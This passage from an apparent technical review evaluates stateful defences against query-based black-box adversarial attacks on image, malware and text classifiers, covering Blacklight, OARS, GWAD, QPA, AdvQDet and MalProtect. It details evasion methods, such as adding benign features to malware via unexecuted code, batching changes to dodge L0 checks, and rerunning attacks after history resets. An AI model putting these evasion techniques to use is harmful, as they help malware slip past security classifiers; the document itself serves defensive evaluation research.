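The alterations described so far were random or fixed in advance, but OARS adjusts the search using the detector's responses. Attacks using OARS succeeded against Blacklight in about 87% of cases in tests by Wang and colleagues and about 78% in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

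These results contradict the strongest claim in the Blacklight paper. Li and colleagues argued that an attacker has two conflicting goals, because queries far enough apart to avoid detection are too far apart to guide the search. Their evidence was an attacker who knew the detector's settings except for the salts, and who avoided detection but never found an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues also found that the Boundary Attack stopped converging when its steps became large enough to evade their encoder, which seemed to support the same view.

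The conflict is real, but later results show that attackers can usually evade detection despite it. The attacker in Li and colleagues' test changed every window of the image so that no hashes would match. Evasion requires a much smaller change, because Blacklight allows up to 25 matches out of 50. The test therefore showed only that this excessive strategy fails.

Lowering T narrows the range in which an attack can avoid detection and still succeed, but it also flags more legitimate queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider lowering T impractical as a defence because it wouldn't stop the stronger adaptive attacks.

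### Newer detectors in the 2026 tests

Several groups responded with detectors designed to withstand OARS. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. GWAD looks at the pattern of changes between consecutive queries, QPA links similar queries into graphs, and AdvQDet compares encodings from a specially trained image encoder. Ali and colleagues say that OARS was reported to have a 0% success rate against all three, but the QPA paper reports 4.08%.

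GWAD failed against the ordinary Square Attack. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged 8.7% of the queries. With a budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of the images, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. Nearly all the successful examples at the smaller budget also met the L2 limit on total change used in GWAD's original tests, so the different limit doesn't explain the failure.

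The results for QPA differed more between the two distances. The Square Attack succeeded on 1.0% of ImageNet images with L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and on 32.5% with an L∞ budget of 0.05. But for a 224 × 224 colour image, that L∞ budget allows an L2 distance of up to 0.05 × √150,528, or 19.4. The higher success rate may therefore be due more to the size of the allowed change than to the type of distance.

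Ali and colleagues then used their own patch attack, which disguises the queries so that they resemble one another less and removes the disguise at the end to bring the final example within the budget. They compared it with a version of the Square Attack that makes larger changes at each step. In a single run against QPA with a budget of 0.05, the patch attack cut detection coverage from 17.2% to 2.6%. But it succeeded on 34.5% of images, compared with 59.5% for the modified Square Attack.

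AdvQDet was the hardest detector to evade. Its designers reported that it stopped every attack they tried, including those strengthened with OARS, and Ali and colleagues confirmed that the Square Attack with OARS never succeeded. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of images, always with its first query, when a stateful detector has no earlier query to compare it with. The patch attack did much better, especially when Ali and colleagues repeated it with new random choices and a cleared history. They also raised the budget when progress stalled, and counted the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeded.

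To counter the patch attack, they added random resized cropping, which cuts a random part out of each image and enlarges it to the original size. This often removes some of the disguise. The table gives the results for 200 ImageNet images:

| L∞ budget reached | Total runs | Success against AdvQDet | Success with cropping added | Coverage | Coverage with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 21.0% | 11.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
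| 0.05 | 5 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 21.5% | 54.7% | 69.0% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 54.0% | 35.0% | 53.8% | 68.0% |
| 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Cropping reduced the success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points, or about a third of its earlier value. At the budget used in the AdvQDet paper, it cut the rate after ten runs by nearly half. An attacker can recover some of the lost success with more queries and other adjustments. Together, these adjustments and an increase in the limit from 700 to 5,000 queries raised success in a single run against the cropped version from 11% to 17%. The defender also has to check how cropping affects accuracy on legitimate images, because it can remove the object to be classified.

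The repeated runs depend on the detector regularly clearing its history. If it clears it once a day, 22 runs take about three weeks, whereas the attacker who waited for a reset after every refusal by Blacklight needed at least three years.

High coverage doesn't prevent this kind of gradual success. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the modified Square Attack's queries, so it answered about two in a run of 700. Yet the attack had succeeded on 49% of images after 22 runs, with the budget raised to 0.09. Each run gives the attacker a few more guesses, and a weak classifier will eventually get one of them wrong. Ali and colleagues attribute errors on the first query to the classifier, and no change to τ would prevent those errors.

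AdvQDet also flagged many legitimate images. It compares encodings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared L2 distance is 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so AdvQDet's limits of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to L2 thresholds of about 0.45 and 0.32. Ali and colleagues counted how often a traffic sign matched a sign of a different class. At the stricter limit of 0.95, which AdvQDet's designers use for traffic signs, AdvQDet flagged 0.5% of stop signs, 32% of signs for a speed limit of 30 and 73% of those for 80. At 0.90, it flagged 91% of the signs for 30 and 99.5% of those for 80.

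These errors are worse than refusals, because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored result for the earlier image. It could therefore return "30" for a photograph of an 80 sign. The errors occur because the encoder learned to ignore small differences between pictures, and two speed limit signs may differ only in the number.

Ali and colleagues recommend that any test of a stateful detector measure false positives, use both L2 and L∞ attacks, restart the attacks, try several budgets and include an attack designed for the detector. The conflicting results for Blacklight suggest testing targeted and untargeted versions of each attack as well, and reporting each version's coverage and success rate alongside its success rate without a detector.

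## Moving the check to malware and text

The tests so far all used images, where an attacker has to keep the changes small so that the picture still shows the same thing. But a program can gain thousands of new features and still be harmful. When Rashid and Such tried an L0 detector on malware, an average of between 44% and 71% of the samples were still labeled benign, depending on the dataset. By contrast, a version of Blacklight for text stopped every attack that Li and colleagues ran against it.

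### The malware test

Rashid and Such used binary feature vectors from three public collections of programs. The features include permissions, system calls and network addresses:

| Dataset | Contents | Features | Programs used per class | Malware samples attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | Android apps from 2017 and 2018 | 10,000 | 15,778 | 234 |
| SLEIPNIR | Windows programs | 22,761 | 19,696 | 230 |
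| DREBIN | Android apps | 58,975 | 5,560 | 229 |

The L0 detector flags a query if it differs from any stored query in fewer than 10 features. The history of stored queries held up to 10,000 entries. Before each attack, Rashid and Such added randomly chosen programs to it to represent ordinary traffic.

They paired the detector with six classifiers that already had some protection against adversarial examples. Two were single neural networks, one trained with adversarial training and the other with defensive distillation, which is meant to make a network less sensitive to small changes. Two were groups of models that decided by majority or by veto. The last two, Morphence and StratDef, are moving target defences, which vary the model that answers so that an attacker can't study a fixed one.

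The attacks use feature transplantation: the attacker adds features found in benign programs to the malware's vector until the classifier labels it benign. The attacker sees only the label. The added features are either picked at random or, if the attacker has the classifier's training data, chosen according to how common they are in benign programs. After each change, the test restores any feature the attacker is not allowed to alter, such as a permission that an app requests from the phone.

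These rules only approximate a working program, because the test runs entirely on feature vectors. Rashid and Such cite earlier work in which more than 60% of the examples made under similar rules ran as expected in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The evasion rates therefore probably overstate the share of samples that would work as real malware.

### Evasion and false alarms

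Rashid and Such also tested PRADA and the k-nearest detector of Chen and colleagues, without the encoder, which works only on images. The table gives the average evasion rates for the attack informed by the training data:

| Dataset | L0 detector | PRADA | k-nearest detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% |
| SLEIPNIR | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% |
| DREBIN | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% |

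No detector came close to stopping the attack on all three datasets. The random version of the attack did nearly as well, with an evasion rate above 60% against these detectors in most cases.

The L0 detector's benefit is harder to judge. Without any stateful detector, the informed attack's evasion rate, averaged across the six classifiers, peaked at 84% on AndroZoo, 94% on SLEIPNIR and 91% on DREBIN as the attacker's query limit rose. The figures in the table appear to be averages over all the query limits, so subtracting them from these peaks would exaggerate the detector's effect. The comparison also gives no detection coverage for the L0 detector, so it is unclear whether the detector flagged few queries or flagged many of them too late.

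Small differences in the table mean little. On DREBIN, the L0 and k-nearest detectors differ by 1.4 percentage points, which is about three of the 229 samples.

PRADA appeared to perform best on SLEIPNIR partly because it flagged benign programs. Rashid and Such sent each system more than 1,000 queries, 10% to 90% of them adversarial examples computed on substitute models. The rest were half benign programs and half unmodified malware. PRADA had a very high false positive rate on nearly all the datasets, and Rashid and Such conclude that it was labeling most queries as malware instead of telling them apart. One possible reason is that distances between ordinary programs don't follow the bell curve that PRADA relies on.

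The k-nearest detector also had a high false positive rate on both Android datasets, while the L0 detector's rate stayed close to that of the classifier without a detector.

This favourable result has limits. When 90% of 1,000 queries are adversarial, only about 50 are benign programs, so one false alarm changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The rate also counts only benign programs that the system calls malware, so it leaves out cases where the detector flags an unmodified malware sample submitted by a security researcher.

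The test also used programs picked at random from the datasets, whereas developers often submit successive versions of one app. An update that adds three system calls and removes two has an L0 distance of 5 from the previous version, so the detector would flag it. The test is therefore weak evidence about false positives on a service that developers use to check each new build.

### Why near-duplicates are optional for malware

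Feature transplantation works because a program can contain code that never runs. An attacker can fill this code with calls to system functions common in benign programs, and a classifier that only reads the file will record them as features. The malicious code stays unchanged. Rashid and Such point out that adding features in bulk increases the distance between queries without disrupting the program, while a change that large would ruin an image.

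Moving the check to malware and text removes the perturbation budget, so the guarantee that a threshold above 2ε offers for queries within the budget no longer applies. Only the number of features the attacker can change limits how far apart two malware queries can be.

Large steps also hinder this attacker less. Feature transplantation doesn't estimate a gradient, so its queries don't have to stay close to one point. The attacker expects benign features to push the verdict towards "benign", and adding more of them at once will often push it further. Rashid and Such add that changing a feature from 0 to 1 affects the prediction more than changing a pixel value by 0.01, so attacks on binary features need fewer queries. In most of their tests, 100 or fewer queries were enough.

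They also ran three image attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on the adversarially trained malware classifier. None produced a successful example after the features were rounded to zeros and ones and the forbidden changes were undone. Random feature transplantation succeeded on more than 80% of samples against the same classifier. So the attacks whose queries are most clearly near-duplicates on images are no threat to this classifier, at least unless they are redesigned for binary features.

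Some malware attacks send near-duplicate queries. The attacks that Rashid and Such adapted originally changed one feature per query, so successive queries would have an L0 distance of 1. A threshold of 10 would catch the first such change. Rashid and Such modified the attacks to add features in batches of random size. The high evasion rates therefore depend on batching, which an attacker can do without knowing about the detector.

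Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues (2022) got better results with a similarity-based malware detector. In *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting*, they combined a learned similarity encoder with a second neural network that judges the sequence of queries. They reported a detection rate of 93.1% on malware for ARM processors, which are common in connected industrial equipment, though this figure isn't directly comparable with an evasion rate. Because the method relies on attacks sending highly similar queries, the result is evidence that query histories can be useful for detecting malware, but not that they can stop an attacker who adds features in large batches.

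### How quickly the new features run out

The L0 detector will eventually flag this kind of attack, because each batch contains fewer features that the malware doesn't already have. A simplified calculation, which is not from Rashid and Such, shows how long this takes.

Suppose the malware lacks M features that occur in benign programs. For each query, the attacker adds a random selection from the whole list, and the share selected is equally likely to be anything between none and all. On average the selection covers half the list, so it includes half the features that are still missing. Features stay in place once the attacker has added them. The expected number of new features in the k-th query is therefore

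M / 2ᵏ

With M = 10,000, this gives 5,000 new features in the first query, 2,500 in the second and 1,250 in the third. The ninth query adds 19.5 on average, and the tenth is the first to add fewer than 10, at 9.8. The closest stored query will normally be the previous one from the same attack, so the number of new features is also the L0 distance that the detector measures.

The expected number falls below 10 at the twelfth query for M = 22,761 and at the thirteenth for M = 58,975. These are upper limits for SLEIPNIR and DREBIN, because the malware already has some of the features and benign programs may not use all the others.

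Individual attacks vary widely around these averages, and a single small batch triggers a flag. In the same model with M = 10,000, about 6.3 queries pass on average before one adds fewer than 10 new features. Some attacks would draw a small batch much sooner.

The first flag rarely prevents a successful attack, because the attacker has usually added almost every feature on the list by the time it arrives. Either the classifier has already labeled the malware benign, or the few remaining features probably wouldn't have changed its label.

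In the real attacks, unlike in the model, each query also adds the next feature from an ordered list, the restoration step undoes some additions, and the attacker may remove features. Rashid and Such tested an attack that adds a limited number of features at each step and removes a fixed percentage of the features the program can do without. This keeps the queries further apart, and the attacker need not run out of new features to add. The attack's average evasion rate was 72.9% against the L0 detector, 61.9% against PRADA and 67.7% against the k-nearest detector. These results cover only the two Android datasets and the adversarially trained classifier, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier averages over six classifiers.

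### Where the threshold of 10 came from

Rashid and Such justify the threshold by saying that lower ones could easily miss attacks. They cite Blacklight, PRADA and the detector by Chen and colleagues, but none of these counts differing features, so the citations don't support choosing 10 over 5 or 50.

The argument also rules out only thresholds below 10. If lower thresholds miss attacks, a threshold above 10 would miss even fewer, and only measuring false positives can show how high to set it. Hooda and colleagues describe it as normal practice for designers of stateful detectors to pick thresholds by hand, keeping the values that work well in tests. Rashid and Such report results for only one L0 threshold, and there appears to be no published comparison of several L0 thresholds for malware.

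The same threshold of 10 applies to all three datasets, although it represents 0.1% of the features in AndroZoo, 0.04% in SLEIPNIR and 0.02% in DREBIN. It might seem that the threshold should rise in proportion to the number of features, but this would also be wrong. If one program has a features, another has b, and they share s of them, their L0 distance is

a + b − 2s

This formula depends on how many features each program has and how many the two share, not on the total number of features in the dataset. Two apps with 50 features each can differ in at most 100, whether the vectors have 10,000 positions or a million.

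Raising the threshold would help less than one might expect against feature transplantation. The model with M = 10,000 gives:

| L0 threshold | Query at which the expected number of new features falls below it | Average number of queries before the first flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 6.3 |
| 100 | 7th | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 4th | 1.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the threshold makes the first flag come only about two queries earlier, because the batches shrink exponentially. Even with a threshold of 1,000, the check would usually miss the first altered query, which already contains an average of 5,000 benign features.

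A threshold high enough to catch the first batch would flag ordinary programs too. If a share p of the programs in a dataset have a certain feature, the chance that two randomly chosen programs differ in it is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. When 10,000 features are listed, two random programs therefore differ in at most 5,000 of them on average. The attacker's first step in the model is already that large, and the real average distance between legitimate programs is likely to be much smaller, since most programs have only a small share of the listed features.

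### What the calibrated thresholds show

For the k-nearest detector, Rashid and Such calibrated the threshold on each dataset, using the same 0.1 percentile as Chen and colleagues. This gave thresholds of 94.6 for AndroZoo, 44.4 for SLEIPNIR and 34.4 for DREBIN. They don't say which distance they used, and the original detector uses L2, so a reader could easily assume these are L2 distances.

For AndroZoo, an L2 distance of 94.6 can't be a low percentile of the nearest-neighbour distances between binary vectors. It would mean that about 8,950 of the 10,000 features differ. As shown above, random pairs differ in at most 5,000 features on average, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 70.7. The average distance to the nearest neighbour must be smaller than that, and a low percentile of those distances must be smaller still.

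All three published thresholds are probably L0 distances, which count the features that differ, so they are in the same units as the threshold of 10. All three are simple fractions. The full value for AndroZoo, 94.64749019607844, is 4,827.022 divided by 51. Averages of whole numbers are simple fractions, but averages of square roots almost never are.

If so, the thresholds show how much the datasets differ. DREBIN has nearly six times as many features as AndroZoo, but its threshold is only about a third as high. Scaling τ with the number of features would have given DREBIN the higher threshold instead. The calibrated thresholds are 3.4 to 9.5 times a threshold of 10, though a closest-match detector would need lower ones to keep the same false positive rate.

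Calibration didn't make the k-nearest detector work. Its evasion rate was 20 percentage points lower than the L0 detector's on AndroZoo, where its threshold was highest, but 6.5 points higher on SLEIPNIR. The detector failed partly because it averages over 50 neighbours, and a malware attack may finish before sending that many queries. If the attacker's queries were identical and the nearest ordinary programs were all at a distance of 2τ, more than 25 of the 50 neighbours would have to come from the attack before the average fell below τ. But the attacker's queries are far apart at first, which delays detection further.

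The high false positive rate on both Android datasets is more puzzling, because the calibrated threshold should have flagged only about 0.1% of new programs of the same kind. One possible explanation is that many queries in that test were malware samples altered to look benign to a classifier, so a benign app may have had more close neighbours in the query history than in the training data. Another is that the software treated "0.1" as a fraction instead of a percentage and flagged the lowest tenth of the scores, which would produce a false positive rate of about 10%. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between them.

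Either way, a threshold chosen on ordinary programs controls false positives only while the query history resembles the calibration data. It also doesn't make an attack's queries closer together.

### Blacklight on film reviews

Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight to text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative. They replaced each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the word is used, and joined the lists into one long row. The remaining steps follow the image version.

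The text version uses shorter windows and fewer hashes per fingerprint than the image version because text produces shorter rows. It still requires more than half of the hashes to match.

They tested this version with three query-based attacks on IMDB, a collection of film reviews:

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Detection coverage | Success with Blacklight |
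|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 86% | 537 | 99.7% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 100% | 669 | 99.7% | 0% |
| HardLabel | 100% | 4,642 | 99.9% | 0% |

On average, Blacklight flagged the second query of each attack. At these levels of coverage, the server would answer only about two of TextBugger's 537 queries and five of HardLabel's 4,642.

The text attacks are easier to catch than feature transplantation because they leave most of the text unchanged. The altered review must still mean the same thing to a reader, so the attacker can't replace most of its words. This limit works much like the perturbation budget on images, though the attacker doesn't measure it with an L_p distance.

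The length of the text affects how well the fingerprint works. If each of n words has an embedding of e numbers and each window covers w numbers, a text has ne − w + 1 windows. Replacing one word changes at most e + w − 1 of them. With e = 300, a common size, and w = 20, the default for CIFAR-10, one replacement in a 200-word review affects about 0.5% of the windows, and an attacker would need to replace about 94 scattered words to change half of them. In a 10-word message, one replacement affects nearly 11% and five affect more than half. These settings are only illustrative, but a detector that works on film reviews could miss attacks on short messages.

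The false positive rate on IMDB was 0.49%, compared with less than 0.1% on each of the four image tasks at the default settings. Li and colleagues mention that Twitter handled 340 million posts a day. At 0.49%, a service of that size would wrongly flag about 1.7 million posts a day. The rate on posts could be higher or lower, because they are much shorter than reviews and many are copies of one another. Form letters, forwarded messages and replies that quote the original would also look like near-duplicates.

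There is less evidence for the text result than for the image results. Li and colleagues describe their design as initial, and they tested it on one dataset without attacks adapted to the detector. Attacks adapted in this way later defeated the image version in most cases.

### What to measure again in a new domain

A defender who moves a distance check to another kind of data must first choose which units to compare. Replacing one word counts as one difference if the detector compares words, but it can count as 300 if the detector compares embedding values. If the detector compares letters position by position, adding one letter at the start of a 1,000-letter text shifts every later letter by one position, so the L0 distance counts almost all of them as changed. Inserting a byte near the start of a program file has the same effect. Overlapping windows that can match at different positions,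 or a distance that counts insertions and deletions, will describe these changes better.

The effect of extra dimensions on the threshold depends on the distance used. Larger pictures need a higher raw L2 threshold. For binary programs, adding 10,000 features that no program has leaves every L0 distance unchanged, while adding 10,000 common features could increase the distances considerably. After any change to the feature set, the defender should therefore recalculate the distances between real inputs rather than scale the old threshold in proportion to the number of dimensions.

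The next factor is the density of legitimate data, or how close ordinary queries lie to one another. The calibration procedure for images still applies, but the near-duplicates are different. For malware, they include successive builds of an app, programs that share a large software library, and copies of one program with different settings. A random sample from a research dataset may contain few of these, so a defender can estimate their effect by submitting a series of real updates in order and recording the L0 distance between each version and the closest earlier one.

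The size of an attack step has to come from attacks that succeed in the new domain. For each query in such an attack, the defender records the distance A to the closest earlier query, and for each legitimate query the corresponding distance L. For a closest-match detector with threshold τ:

detection coverage = P(A < τ)

false positive rate = P(L < τ)

The check is useful only if some threshold gives high coverage with an acceptable false positive rate. Suppose 95% of an attack's queries have A below 5, and only 0.1% of legitimate queries have L below 8. Any threshold from 5 to 8 would work well. But if the attack's early steps change thousands of features and legitimate programs differ in a few hundred, no threshold will catch those steps without flagging most legitimate queries.

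Average coverage over a whole attack can hide this problem, since the late queries may be close together even though the early ones are not. If an attack can succeed within ten queries, the defender should calculate P(A < τ) for each of those queries.

It also helps to repeat the attack with larger steps and record how often it succeeds. On images, NES and HopSkipJump usually failed with much larger steps, whereas the malware attacks usually succeeded with large batches of features. If an attack still usually succeeds with large steps, changing τ will make little difference, and the defender needs a signal other than closeness.

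## What to add when distance alone fails

A distance check misses attack queries that lie far apart and wrongly flags legitimate queries that lie close together. Since 2023, several groups have tried to fix these errors by combining distance with other evidence or by changing how the detector measures distance.

### Several scores for malware

Rashid and Such designed MalProtect to catch malware attacks that add features in large batches. It calculates six scores for each query, and a small trained decision model combines them to detect attacks. The query reaches the classifier only if the decision model detects no attack.

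One score uses the distance. Let m be the smallest L0 distance from the new query to any stored query, and M the average L0 distance between programs in the classifier's training data. Then

S₁ = −(m − M) / M = 1 − m/M

The score is 1 for an exact copy, 0 for a query at the average distance, and negative for anything further away.

Another score counts shared features. Malware has to keep the features that do its harm, so successive versions share them however many benign features the attacker adds. If c is the largest number of features that the new query shares with any one stored query, and C is the average number that two training programs share, then

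S₂ = (c − C) / C

Suppose the training programs have 60 features on average and any two share 20, which makes their average L0 distance 60 + 60 − 2 × 20 = 80. An attacker starts with malware that has 50 features and has already sent a version with 100 benign features added. The next query adds 40 more, for a total of 190. It differs from the stored version in 40 features and shares 150 with it, so

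S₁ = 1 − 40/80 = 0.5

S₂ = (150 − 20) / 20 = 6.5

An L0 threshold of 10 would let this query through. An unrelated program with 60 features, whose closest match also has 60 and shares 30 of them, would score only 0.25 and 0.5. If the attacker had added 200 features instead of 40, S₁ would have fallen to −1.5 but S₂ would still be 6.5.

Rashid and Such describe the scores as lying between 0 and 1, but the formulas don't limit them to that range. Someone who rebuilds the detector and caps S₂ at 1 would no longer be able to distinguish a moderately suspicious query from an extremely suspicious one.

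Two of the other scores use the number of features in the query. One compares this number with the training average, and the other compares it with the mean plus three standard deviations of the feature counts in the query history. In the example, the first score is (190 − 60) / 60, or about 2.2. Together with S₁ and S₂, these scores separate the parts of the L0 distance formula, a + b − 2s. A plain L0 check uses only the total, so many new features can hide a large overlap.

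The last two scores come from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an input and reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on legitimate queries reconstructs similar queries well and makes larger errors on unusual combinations of features. MalProtect compares a query's reconstruction error with the largest error on the training data and, separately, with the errors in the query history.

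### How well the scores worked

The decision model must be trained on examples of attacks. Rashid and Such filled a query history with random training programs, sent both legitimate and attack queries, and labelled each set of scores by whether an attack was under way, which gave them more than 1,000 examples. A logistic regression and a neural network trained on these examples performed about equally well.

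These are the results for the attack informed by the training data, averaged over the six classifiers:

| Dataset | Peak evasion rate without a stateful detector | Evasion rate with MalProtect | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 13% | 6 |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 5% | 6 |
| DREBIN | 91% | 6% | 2 |

MalProtect kept the attack's evasion rate to about 20% or less on every classifier it protected, and the false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone. These figures are for whichever decision model did better. With the plain L0 detector, average evasion rates were 44% to 71%.

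Rashid and Such then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output, to see which scores mattered most. The autoencoder error relative to the training data influenced both decision models the most on all three datasets. The scores based on similarity, including distance, had less influence.

The defender can calculate the most influential score from a single query, without the query history. This may explain why MalProtect needed only two queries to detect an attack on DREBIN, when the history contained almost nothing from the attack. Adding a first batch of thousands of features produces a vector unlike that of any real program. However, Rashid and Such don't report results with individual scores removed, so we can't tell from the ranking how much protection MalProtect would lose without the distance.

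The MalProtect paper also tests the defense against an attacker who knows its design, using an attack that limits additions and removes some features at each step. The evasion rate did not rise significantly on either Android dataset. It sometimes fell as the attacker removed more features, probably because these included benign features that had helped change the verdict. The Windows dataset allows only additions, so this attack can't be run on it.

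This is a fairly weak test of an attacker with full knowledge, because the attack follows a fixed procedure and doesn't calculate MalProtect's scores when choosing features. An attacker who knew the design could calculate them.

App updates are another open question. In the example, an update that adds three features to a 60-feature app and removes two would score 0.94 for distance and 1.9 for shared features, both well above the unrelated program's scores. Its feature count and autoencoder error should stay normal, so a decision model could learn to allow it, but only if the training examples included updates, and Rashid and Such don't mention any. They note that malware changes over time and that the defender may have to update both the scores and the decision model.

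### The direction of successive changes

On images, attackers can avoid a distance threshold by taking larger steps, and OARS adapts the step size to the detector. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore look at the direction of the changes between queries instead of their size. Their detector, GWAD (Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection), takes three successive queries and calculates

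δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁

delta similarity = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ ‖δᵢ‖)

A detector can also measure the cosine of the angle between one change in the query and the next. The cosine is 1 if both changes go in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if the second reverses the first. Doubling the size of every change does not affect it.

Attacks that estimate gradients repeatedly produce the same few values, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Park and colleagues cite a bound showing that, for random vectors with 3,072 entries of 1 or −1, fewer than 0.07% of pairs have a cosine outside ±0.072.

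HopSkipJump queries the points x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the u's are random directions of the same length ℓ. The changes between successive queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. If the u's are at right angles to each other, the dot product of these changes is −ℓ² and each change has length √2·ℓ, so the delta similarity is −ℓ² / (2ℓ²) = −0.5.

NES queries points on opposite sides of the centre x, in the order x + u₁, x − u₁, x + u₂. The changes between successive queries are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂. Their dot product is −2ℓ² and their lengths are 2ℓ and √2·ℓ, so the delta similarity is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

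Ordinary queries also average about −0.5 (Park and colleagues measured −0.49 on CIFAR-10), because the middle image appears in both changes with opposite signs. So the average can't distinguish HopSkipJump from ordinary traffic, but the spread can. The standard deviation for ordinary images was about 0.39, whereas most of HopSkipJump's values lie almost exactly at −0.5, or at ±1 during its searches along a line.

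GWAD sorts the latest 256 values into a histogram and passes it to a neural network, which classifies it as ordinary traffic or one of six attacks. For each attack, Park and colleagues trained the network on 1,500 histograms recorded while attacking just ten images. For ordinary traffic, they drew values from four normal distributions instead of using real queries.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 detected at least 99.4% of the histograms from each of the six attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it also detected every histogram from QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data. In the same comparison, Blacklight detected only 24% of the Boundary Attack's queries.

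GWAD also did better than Blacklight on similar but legitimate images:

| Legitimate queries | False positive rate, Blacklight | False positive rate, GWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 0.00% |
| Night-time infrared images from aircraft | 16.92% | 1.29% |
| Heads cut from successive film frames | 25.47% | 17.99% |

The film frames remain a problem, perhaps because a person moving steadily across the screen also produces regular changes from one query to the next.

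OARS never succeeded against GWAD when combined with NES, HopSkipJump or QEBA, and it succeeded 5% of the time with the Square Attack. Against Blacklight, OARS succeeded 75% to 98% of the time. Park and colleagues also tried attackers who kept changing the average of their random noise. Detection stayed at 100% until the shifts reached about a quarter of the image's brightness range, and at slightly larger shifts NES succeeded only 10% of the time.

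GWAD's main weakness is that it relies on patterns typical of gradient estimation. The Square Attack uses random search and doesn't estimate a gradient, and Ali and colleagues found that even its ordinary version succeeded against GWAD on most CIFAR-10 images.

Park and colleagues tested only images, but feature transplantation would probably also produce a clear pattern in delta similarity. If each query only adds new features, successive changes never involve the same feature, so the delta similarity is exactly 0. But a malware attack may finish within a few queries, before GWAD has enough values to recognise a pattern.

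### An L0 check that screens the queries

GWAD compares successive queries, so unrelated queries in between destroy the pattern it detects. Detection remained perfect with up to 1.5 unrelated queries per attack query, fell to about 80% with two, and dropped to almost zero with ten. Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, needed 2,221 queries by itself and 7,095 with 2.5 unrelated queries for each of its own, a manageable increase for the attacker. On a busy service that keeps one shared history, other users would supply the unrelated queries, so the attacker would not need to send any.

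Park and colleagues solved this with a screening step that removes queries unlike any recent one. The screener shrinks each image to 32 × 32 grey pixels and marks the edges in the picture. It stores a 1 for each edge pixel and a 0 for each of the others, which takes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. It then compares this summary with those of the last 100 queries and keeps the query if, for at least one of them,

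(number of bits that differ) / (number of ones in both summaries together) < θ

The numerator is the L0 distance between the two summaries. Dividing it by the total number of ones in both adjusts for how much detail the pictures contain, which a fixed L0 threshold does not do. Two detailed pictures that each have 200 edge pixels and share 180 of them have an L0 distance of 40 and a ratio of 0.1. Two plain pictures that each have 25 edge pixels and share 5 of them also have an L0 distance of 40, but their ratio is 0.8.

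The same ratio might help with malware, although Park and colleagues didn't test it there. In the MalProtect example, the attacker's second altered version gives 40/340, or 0.12, and the unrelated program gives 60/120, or 0.5. But the ratio would not catch the attack's first batch, because going from 50 features to 150 gives 100/200, or 0.5, the same as for the unrelated program.

When there were ten unrelated queries for each attack query, the screener raised GWAD's detection rate from almost zero to more than 99.2%. Comparing each query with up to 1,000 earlier ones made little difference.

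However, the screener can recognise an attack query only if it still stores a summary of a similar one. On a platform that receives 300 million images a day, 1,000 summaries cover less than a third of a second of traffic. The screener also reintroduces the weakness of distance checks, because it discards an attack query whose edges have changed enough, and GWAD never receives it. Park and colleagues tested GWAD alone against OARS, and GWAD with the screener against unrelated queries, but they did not test both evasion methods together.

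An attacker could also alternate between several source images. The screener can group similar queries into separate channels and calculate delta similarity within each channel. In preliminary tests with two images at once, this method detected over 99% of the attack.

### Groups of queries instead of pairs

OARS can evade detectors that judge each query by its closest match. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), a detector by Li, Zhang and colleagues, instead adds up the similarities within a group of queries, so many weak matches can count as much as a few strong ones.

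QPA reduces each image to a fixed number of hashes and measures the similarity of two images as the share of hashes they have in common. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a threshold. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the similarities within a small set of ordinary images, typically 1,000. Queries connected by links form a group, and the group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

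Summing the similarities matters because an adaptive attacker can keep each one low. A group of 300 attack queries with a similarity of 0.3 on each link scores 299 × 0.3 = 89.7, while two nearly identical uploads with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.95. An average would make the two uploads look more suspicious than the attack.

QPA then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the largest value in a set is an outlier:

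G = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation

With 1,000 groups and the significance level of 0.01 that Li, Zhang and colleagues chose, G has to exceed about 4.2 for the test to find an outlier. Their paper prints this comparison backwards, so an implementation that follows the text would be wrong. If the test finds an outlier, QPA repeats it on the remaining groups until it finds no more.

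A long run of legitimate video frames could also have a high total. QPA therefore passes outliers to a graph neural network, a model that classifies a set of linked points by its structure. An attack typically sends a cluster of queries around one point, moves a step and sends another cluster, a pattern that ordinary traffic rarely forms. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained this network separately for each dataset, on five recorded runs of each attack.

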